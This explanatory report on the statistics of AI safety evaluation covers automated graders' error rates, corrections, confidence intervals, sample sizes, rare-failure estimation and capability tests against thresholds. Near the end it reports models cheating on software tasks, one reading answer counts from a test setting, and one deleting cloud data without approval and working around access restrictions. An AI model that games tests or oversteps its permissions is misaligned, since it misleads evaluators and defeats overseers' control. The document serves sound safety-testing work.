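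### From agreement to error rates

*SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take spoken input, includes a full comparison of human and automated labels on 500 replies:

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader matched the human labels on 454 of the 500 replies, or 90.8%. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, based on the row and column totals. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.81.

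Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, here 183 of 186, or 98.4%. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes, here 271 of 314, or 86.3%. A tester needs both figures because kappa, which is 0.81 here, depends on how common harm is in the sample and doesn't show how the grader would perform at a different rate of harm. If this grader had the same error rates on a model that gave harmful replies 1% of the time, it would flag about 14.5% of the replies, almost all of them wrongly.

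Raw agreement can also overstate a grader's consistency. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six graders to judge the same replies in six languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.67% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it called nearly everything safe. Graders were generally more consistent on violence. The researchers had no human labels, so these figures measure consistency, not whether the verdicts were right.

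In *MHSafeEval*, by contrast, the grader caught 91.5% to 95.2% of harmful replies despite its low kappa. Sensitivity and specificity for each category show which kind of error to expect.

### How graders have done against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most discouraging results. Researchers tried five ways of getting harmful replies from four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised safety graders did only slightly better than guessing on average. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. On plain harmful requests, one grader was right about 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from Gemma-27B.

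But people labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right, so accuracy across all replies would probably be higher. Because of this selection, the study also can't show how much harm graders miss. Its best evidence concerns false alarms, since people judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies, about 22%, to be harmful. One jailbreak method tries many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply most likely to be harmful. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

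Newer and larger graders still miss some harm. *Jev-as-a-Reward* included 10 harmful replies that an automated safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. The sample is very small, and the researchers picked these replies because one grader had missed them, so the result is weak evidence of overall sensitivity. But it does suggest that graders miss some of the same harms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so a panel of models can't replace human labels.

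*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice that a patient has left something out. The study cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and asked four models to reply. In a sample of 50 replies, four automated graders accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%, so the size of the gap depends on which clinician's standard the tester uses. The cuts were also imperfect, as 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample could still be answered without the missing text.

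The direction of error varied across these studies. Graders flagged too many responses in *SARSteer* and *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and too few in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and Afrasyab's study. Testers therefore can't assume that automated scores err on the side of caution, and have to measure the error for each test.

### Length, style and the grader's own family

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Safe replies often begin with an apology, so a grader might learn to reward apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by showing 11 graders two equally safe copies of the same reply, one of which began with an apology. Nine graders preferred the apologetic copy, GPT-4 Turbo almost every time, and one strongly preferred the other copy. When the graders compared replies from different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate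 by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the two replies changed it by up to 29 points. Graders that agreed more with people were not always harder to fool.

Length had less effect in that study, and most of the affected graders preferred the shorter reply. Length matters more when graders award points for each useful item in a reply, because longer replies have more chances to earn points. OpenAI adjusts for this on HealthBench, its set of health conversations. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged 2,894 characters, so its score fell from 56.6 to 54.0.

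Testers can look for such biases with *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a ready-made tool that changes the layout, wording or length of replies but not their meaning, and checks that the verdict stays the same. It also rewrites replies so that the verdict should change. In one test, the researchers edited records of AI agents at work to introduce violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16. When they edited records to comply with the rules, it judged 15 of 16 correctly. These rates are rough because there were so few records, but planting violations is an easy way to find missed harm, which is rare in ordinary samples.

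Graders may also favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT graders tended to give higher scores to other models from the same company, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. The effects were often small, but they still matter when all the models score highly, because a gap of 0.02 can decide the ranking.

To test for this, several graders and at least one person score every model's replies to the same questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) takes how much a grader favours one model over the others and subtracts how much people favour it, which removes real differences in quality. It then subtracts the average preference of graders from other families. The remainder is the family bias, which was close to zero for all three families in that study.

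Afrasyab did find a bias after allowing for each grader's general leniency. It favored GPT-5.5 by about 10 percentage points, and removing each company's own grader changed which model looked most cautious. The *p*-value was 0.04, but there are only 24 ways to pair four graders with four models, so the test could hardly have given a smaller value. Because the evidence is mixed, using a grader from an outside company is a sensible precaution, though the tester still needs to compare its judgments with people's.

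### Correcting the score for grader error

Once the tester knows the grader's error rates, a formula can correct the score. The replies that a grader flags include the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

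If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of 10,000 replies, the true rate of harmful replies is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. That is about 114 harmful replies, of which the grader catches 102. It also flags 2% of the 9,886 harmless replies, which adds 198 false alarms and brings the total to 300. The raw rate is about 2.6 times the true rate, even though the grader is right about 98% of the time.

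Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to automated graders and adds a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in both the test and the hand-labelled sample. A "positive" in that paper is a correct answer, but here it is a harmful reply, so testers using the method need to avoid swapping sensitivity and specificity.

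The interval is often wide. If the tester in the example had measured specificity on 200 harmless replies and sensitivity on 100 harmful ones, Lee and colleagues' method would put the true rate between 0% and 3.0%. With 5,000 harmless replies, the range would narrow to 0.6% to 1.7%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because nearly all the replies are harmless. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then spending the remaining labels on whichever error rate adds most to the uncertainty.

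### When the correction breaks down

Small errors in specificity matter most when harm is rare. If the true specificity in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would double to 2.2%. At 0.97 it would be zero, and at 0.96 it would be −1.2%, which is impossible. A negative result means the grader flagged fewer replies than its assumed false-alarm rate would produce on its own. The tester shouldn't just report it as zero, because it shows that chance or a wrong error rate has shifted the result by more than the true rate of harm.

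The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. The grader then flags harmful and harmless replies about equally often, so its verdicts contain almost no information and the formula divides by nearly zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting *J*, the sum minus 1, before trusting any correction. *J* is 0.88 in the worked example, but it was only 0.09 when Mistral Large graded one model's answers to biology questions.

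Comparing models is also difficult because a grader may judge one model's replies more accurately than another's. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1.1%, but the grader's specificity is 0.98 for Model A and 0.97 for Model B, whose careful, detailed replies set off more false alarms. The grader will flag 3.0% of A's replies and 4.0% of B's. If the tester corrects both with A's error rates, B's rate comes out at 2.3%, about twice A's. Fiedler found a real case in the biology questions, where a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate.

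Other methods need fresh labels for each model. One of them, PPI++, starts with the rate that people found in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the grader flags replies in the full test than in the sample. Fiedler found that PPI++ performed better when *J* was low or differed between models. But Lee and colleagues showed that such methods can be biased when the sample and the test contain different mixes of replies, for example when a tester labels replies to challenging prompts and then scores ordinary conversations. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when harm becomes more or less common, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. The safest approach is to label a random or properly weighted sample of each model's own replies to the actual test.

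Graders also sometimes return no verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 gave none for 8 of the 200 replies in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, and OpenAI's filters rejected every request when Afrasyab tried to grade one of the tests with GPT-5.5. The missing verdicts may well be concentrated among the most harmful replies, so dropping them could hide the behavior being measured. When the true rate of harmful replies is around 1%, a missing 4% could include more of them than the grader caught. People should label the replies without verdicts, and the tester should publish how many there were, along with the grader's exact prompt, its error rates for each model and category, and both the raw and the corrected score.

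## How many tests are enough, and what a rate means in real use

A safety score is uncertain even with perfect grading, because testers see only a sample of the replies a model could give. Yu and colleagues found acknowledgments of uncertainty in 198 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, but mostly as disclaimers. Testers can instead calculate how much chance could have moved the score, and they can do this before the test to decide how many items to include. They must then work out what the measured rate means for users, because dangerous requests are much less common in ordinary use than in test sets.

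### The interval around a failure rate

Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 held-out prompts, a failure rate of 1.2%. Another 328 prompts of the same kind might have produced two failures or eight. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The result is therefore consistent with a true failure rate as low as one prompt in 300 or as high as one in 32.

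A common formula for the interval is *p* ± 1.96 standard errors, where *p* is the observed rate, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and *n* is the number of trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for evaluations with many questions, and it works well for a score near 60%. For Claude 2's four failures it gives 0.03% to 2.4%, which is too low at both ends. If a model never fails in the test, the interval has no width, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. For rare failures, testers should use the exact binomial method, which gives the 0.33% to 3.09% range for Claude 2.

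When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a quick 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of *p* gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. No failures in 1,000 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 0.3%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. In DoseBench, the painkiller benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini with a checklist approved none of 114 prohibited doses, but its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 2.6%.

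Measuring a rare rate takes far more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs. Rates this small matter because models have many users. A model that gives one harmful reply in a million will produce about one a day if people send it a million queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

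A confidence interval also depends on which population of questions it is meant to cover. NIST's statistical guidance from February 2026, summarised in its *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of questions like them). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions the benchmark included. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety testers nearly always want the generalized figure because they care about more than the particular prompts they tested. But its interval covers only prompts like those in the test, so even a narrow interval from a deliberately hard set doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

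### Repeated runs and related items

Anthropic sampled five responses to each Claude 2 prompt, or 1,640 in all. The four cases are prompts, and for one of them about half of the sampled responses were bad. Dividing 4 by 1,640 to get 0.24% therefore doesn't give the rate of bad responses. Users would care about that rate because they receive responses, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

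Even with a full count, 1,640 responses would not be 1,640 independent trials, because a model that fails a prompt once is more likely to fail it again. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same result. With *m* runs per prompt, the effective sample size is:

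effective sample = total replies / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts five times each, and the correlation ρ between replies to the same prompt is 0.8. The 1,000 replies then give about as much information as 1,000/4.2, or 238, independent ones. If the model never fails in the test, the tester can't estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The safe choice is then to count prompts instead of replies, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/200, or 1.5%. That is five times the 0.3% bound from treating all 1,000 replies as independent.

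Clustering can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, and testers who translate or reword safety prompts should expect something similar. Clustering was weak in *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biology questions. Which prompt was used explained only 2.2% of the variation in outcomes, so five runs per prompt would give about as much precision as 4.6 independent ones.

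Turns in one conversation are related too, since a model that has accepted a user's delusion at turn five will probably still accept it at turn six. The simplest solution is to count conversations instead of turns. Real conversations also cluster by user. In the largest group that *RAW* (2026) analysed, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once, often with nearly identical prompts.

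*evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates intervals for clustered data by resampling whole clusters. It draws prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each one. It then recomputes the score and repeats the process many times to see how much the score varies. This method also gives no useful interval when the model never fails in the test, because every resample scores zero.

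Adding new items usually reduces uncertainty more than running the same items again. The variance of a score is the variation between items, plus the variation between runs of the same item divided by the number of runs per item, all divided by the number of items. In an example where Miller spreads item difficulty evenly, a second run of every item cuts the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of items always halves the variance. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to remove the variation between runs. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and in one of his examples it triples the smallest variance the tester can reach.

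Extra runs still help show how a model treats a particular prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and reaching 95% took at least three runs. But a majority verdict can hide occasional dangerous replies, as with DoseBench's majority rule. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to a few runs of each task to estimate the results of many more. Its estimates from five runs per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

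Very large numbers of runs reveal failures that a few runs miss. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word each time. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request. Some of these failures may be grader errors, which also accumulate over repeated runs.

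### Comparing two models

Suppose one model scores 0.967 on a safety category and its successor scores 0.901. The failure rate has tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Before the test, the tester should ask how many items it would take to detect a drop of this size. A common target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally safe. For two separate samples, the number of items per model is:

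*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. Here *n* is 7.84 × (0.032 + 0.089) / 0.066², or about 220 items per model. With 50 items, the tester would detect the drop about a quarter of the time, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one.

The number of test items needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a drop from 0.967 to 0.957 takes about 5,700 items per model, and detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. This is a good reason to compare models on hard prompts, even though they don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI says that testing on difficult mental health conversations helps it measure progress more precisely.

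Giving both models the same prompts also helps, because they tend to have trouble with the same ones. Suppose the old model fails 33 of 1,000 prompts, the new one fails 99, and they fail 20 in common. The old model then fails 13 prompts that the new one passes, and the new one fails 79 that the old one passes. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes the variation they share, which reduces the number of prompts needed to detect the drop from about 220 to about 160. As Miller notes, this reduction requires nothing extra, but outsiders can make a paired comparison only if the developer publishes results for each prompt.

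Testing many categories at once makes false alarms more likely. If two equally safe models go through 16 independent categories, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The Bonferroni correction, which *RefusalBench* uses, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 16 categories, each then needs about 400 items instead of 220 to detect the same drop. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to a named set of main tests and labelled the rest exploratory, which keeps readers from treating a chance finding as a main result.

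In safety testing, a missed decline usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for flagging categories. The flagged categories can then be retested on new items, since some will have scored worse only by chance.

Official guidance has begun to recommend this kind of planning. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends power analysis, several trials per item and published uncertainty. Evaluators from ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, developed it. It mostly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of propensity and safeguards. The same formulas apply to safety tests, but the samples have to be much larger when failures are rare.

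### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

A tester who knows where failures are likely can run more tests on those requests, then weight the results by how common each kind of request is in real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are risky, and the tester spends 5,000 runs on risky requests and 5,000 on ordinary ones. If 100 of the risky runs fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 2%, or 0.02%. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have contained only about two failures. But by the rule of three, zero failures in 5,000 ordinary runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06% on ordinary requests, which is three times the overall estimate. The method is precise only if the tester has good evidence that failures outside the risky group are extremely rare.

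Kim and colleagues automated the search for risky inputs. Their method runs a model on varied versions of a maths problem, records which versions it gets wrong, samples more like them and repeats. Failures were very concentrated. On one problem about coloured balls, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. For equal precision, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, though in one case it needed only 3.7 times fewer. The method suits maths templates because researchers can list every name and number that might vary, but nobody can list all the ways people ask for dangerous help.

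Angell and colleagues propose a method that changes the model instead of the prompts. They make an unsafe version by adjusting the model's internal activity, sample harmful replies from it, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model is to write it. On requests where they could check against 10,000 ordinary samples, the method gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on closed models.

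An accurate estimate for one prompt isn't enough, because rewording the prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues estimated that the open model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They also had another model write 25 rewordings of each question, and the chance was 19% for the worst rewording of this one.

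*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare behaviour in stages using only the model's replies. A program finds the most extreme replies, for example the top tenth, generates prompts similar to the ones that caused them, and takes the most extreme tenth again. Three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models produced extremely long replies. But another model's vocabulary determined the mix of prompts, and the researchers say their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

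### Finding rare conversations in real use

Developers can also look for harm in production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released model. The main difficulty is that the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure was 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a larger share than for messages, so a prevalence figure needs to specify whether it counts messages or users.

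Consider a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which looks through a million conversations for something that happens in one of every 10,000:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the problem | 100 | 99 |
| Without the problem | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are right, or about 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

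Counting flags would put the prevalence at 1%, a hundred times the true rate of 0.01%. Correcting for grader error can fix this only if the tester knows the specificity almost exactly. For half the flags to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

A second check on the flagged conversations helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent check that was also 99% accurate would keep 98 of the 99 real cases and only about 100 of the false alarms, so about half of the remaining flags would be right. Automated graders tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so people are a better second check. People also need to review some of the unflagged conversations.

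### From a test rate to exposure

A failure rate on harmful requests tells us how a model responds when someone makes such a request. How often users get harmful replies also depends on how often they ask. Yu and colleagues combine the two in a simple formula:

estimated frequency of harmful replies = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with a chatbot. The table recomputes their results for Claude 3 Haiku. That model dates from March 2024, so the figures only illustrate the method.

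| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calculation | Harmful replies per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93% | 0.194 × 0.0593 | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.79% | 0.152 × 0.0079 | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.049 × 0.0014 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.022 × 0.0005 | 1 |

(One table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. Multiplying out its rows gives about 0.9% and 0.15% instead of the 1.15% and 0.12% here, which match the paper's appendix.)

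The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are close, but the estimated number of harmful replies is almost ten times higher for sexual content, mainly because people ask for it more often. A benchmark that weighted the four categories equally would hide this. Within a category, weighting by prevalence doesn't change the ranking of models, since every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number.

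The formula makes several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It treats every refusal as safe and every other reply as harmful, although a model can answer a question about self-harm well without refusing. It also assumes that benchmark prompts resemble real requests in the same category, but they are often blunter, and a model may refuse blunt requests more readily. The prevalence comes from people who agreed to share their chats, who may differ from users of a medical app or a school tutor. Users may also adapt to the model, for example by rewording a request after a refusal, which raises the number of attempts.

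The WildChat figure for self-harm matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but the two use different definitions, so the match could be a coincidence. A tester who knows the product should use that product's prevalence instead and report a range, because a twofold error in prevalence causes a twofold error in the result. Testers can also forecast more directly from real conversations, which avoids combining two separate sources.

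### Adding severity

The table counts harmful replies but doesn't measure how much damage each one does. The estimated number of harmful replies is about 1,050 times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, so self-harm would matter more overall only if a harmful reply about it did more than about 1,050 times as much damage as one about sexual content. That break-even figure is often more useful than a severity score, because readers can judge whether it is plausible.

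Yu and colleagues also estimate the yearly cost of a failure rate, using copyright as an example. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests in a jailbreak test. They assume that a platform handles 3.65 million queries a year, that about 1% of these are relevant attacks, and that 0.2% of violations lead to a lawsuit. The 1% is the share for all jailbreak attempts, since no estimate exists for copyright alone. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.44 lawsuits a year. At $31,591 per award, the expected cost is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000 because they intend it only as an order of magnitude.

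The expected cost is probably too low because the $31,591 award figure is an average on a logarithmic scale. That average is close to a typical award, but expected cost depends on the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. The same problem affects any harm where rare cases cause most of the damage, so a tester should report the worst plausible cases alongside the average.

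Yu and colleagues' test of replies to US teenagers also accounts for the number of users. For scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of these users and Claude 3%. The automated grader agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled replies, a sample so small that the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 90%. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first could reasonably use the burden figure, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should compare the failure rates.

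## Running capability tests for a safety decision

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure could do. If a model answers 5% of requests for help with making a pathogen, the danger depends on whether its help would work, and measuring that requires a capability test. Developers can also use capability scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, since a model that can't write working software attacks needs less protection against people who want them.

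Capability tests also help show how much usefulness a model loses through safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test in which a coding agent had to finish a task without overwriting the user's own changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.83, but an agent that did nothing would score 1. OpenAI therefore also measured how often the agent both avoided overwrites and completed the task correctly, and the two models tied at 0.44. Training can also improve safety and usefulness together. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, its September model, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones.

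### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, and make sure it doesn't refuse. A capability score is an upper bound on what users could get from the model only if the testers do all this at least as well as any user would. In the introduction to its August 2026 card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its capability tests as giving an upper bound. Later in the card, it uses the safer description of a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might get more out of the model.

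Refusals can easily make a score falsely low. The table gives OpenAI's results for Astra on four biology tests, in percent. Refusals here include partial answers that the model gave for safety reasons.

| Test | Threshold | Original score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 54 | 41.36 | 45.37 |
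| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80 | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4 | 48.44 | 63.46 |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the 60-question multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge depends on how refusals are counted. Its scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. Counting all 16 refusals as right probably overstates what Astra knows, but it would reach the threshold if it knew at least 10 of those answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refused questions, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%.

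Mixing the two scoring methods can also make models look further apart than they are. On the same test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% before adjustment and 83.8% after, while Terra scored 84.1% after adjustment. Comparing GPT-5.4's original score with Terra's adjusted one would show a gain of 19 points instead of 0.3.

A helpful-only version avoids refusals but may differ from the normal version in other ways. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the normal one at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better at predicting which cells coronaviruses can enter (0.45 against 0.42). Both versions scored well below the tests' thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. Anthropic ran its biology tests on several versions of Claude Opus 5, released in July, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. Taking the highest of several noisy scores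 tends to overstate ability, but overstating a dangerous ability is better than understating it.

The length of a test also affects its result. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, and its first success came after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The build it broke into turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

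Repeated attempts raise scores too. On OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of passing. This rule suits an attacker who can keep trying. But repeated attempts can alert defenders, so on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI measures how often a single attempt succeeds.

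More reasoning effort (the amount of thinking a model does before answering) usually helps, but not always. When OpenAI asked models to improve a small language model, those using more effort sometimes focused too narrowly on the test and did worse. Testers should therefore run several effort settings and use the best result. The July card plots many scores across effort levels, so readers can check whether more effort helped.

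Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on software tasks and concluded that its score was not a robust measure of the model's ability. OpenAI is retiring one of its biology tests partly because some versions of Astra found the number of correct answers in the name of a setting on the test computer.

### Low effort for safety, high effort for capability

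In its August card, OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort and safety at the lowest setting, because the vast majority of use happens there. The safety scores describe the model most people use, and the capability scores come closer to what a determined attacker could get, whereas a medium setting for both would serve neither purpose well.

This pairing leaves safety at high effort untested, although ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers can raise Sol's effort with a slider, and an attacker would have good reason to. Extra thinking could make a model safer by giving it time to notice a hidden danger, but it could also make the model more persistent in getting around obstacles.

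There is some evidence of the second effect. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest effort settings is part of the reason. In later tests at maximum effort, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs, against 19% for Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's safeguards, and most of the situations were low-stakes. The figures also don't show how much of the behaviour came from effort, because that would require running the same test at several effort settings.

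A tester could fill the gap by repeating a sample of the safety tests at each setting users can choose, starting with the subjects where the model is most capable of harm. By the calculation in the previous section, about 220 prompts per setting would usually be enough to detect a rise in failures from 3.3% to 9.9%.

### Reading scores against a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering without human intervention.

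Nobody can safely test these abilities directly, so OpenAI uses substitutes, such as the four biology tests in the table, and gives each an "indicative threshold". Three of the thresholds are about the 80th percentile of experts' scores, and the fourth, 80% for hands-on knowledge, comes from the experts' most common answers. The groups of experts are small, and only 12 took the test on unpublished protocols, so that threshold is roughly the third- or fourth-best score.

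In August, Sol and Luna each passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated both as High in biology. Sol failed only the test on published protocols, scoring 44.14% against a threshold of 54%. For the Critical level, Sol fell short on both tests that OpenAI ran. The company skipped a third because it decides by majority, so one more result could not have changed the verdict.

The ratings in the other two areas relied more on judgement. OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity, although Luna was below the threshold on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests and rated both models below High in that area because Sol performed much like the July version on several general tests. Relying on that comparison is sensible for a small update, but it provides weaker evidence than a new test would.

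Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In August, before testing was complete, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level and was tightening security. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

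The automated tests were inconclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws, but it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI put together a new set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

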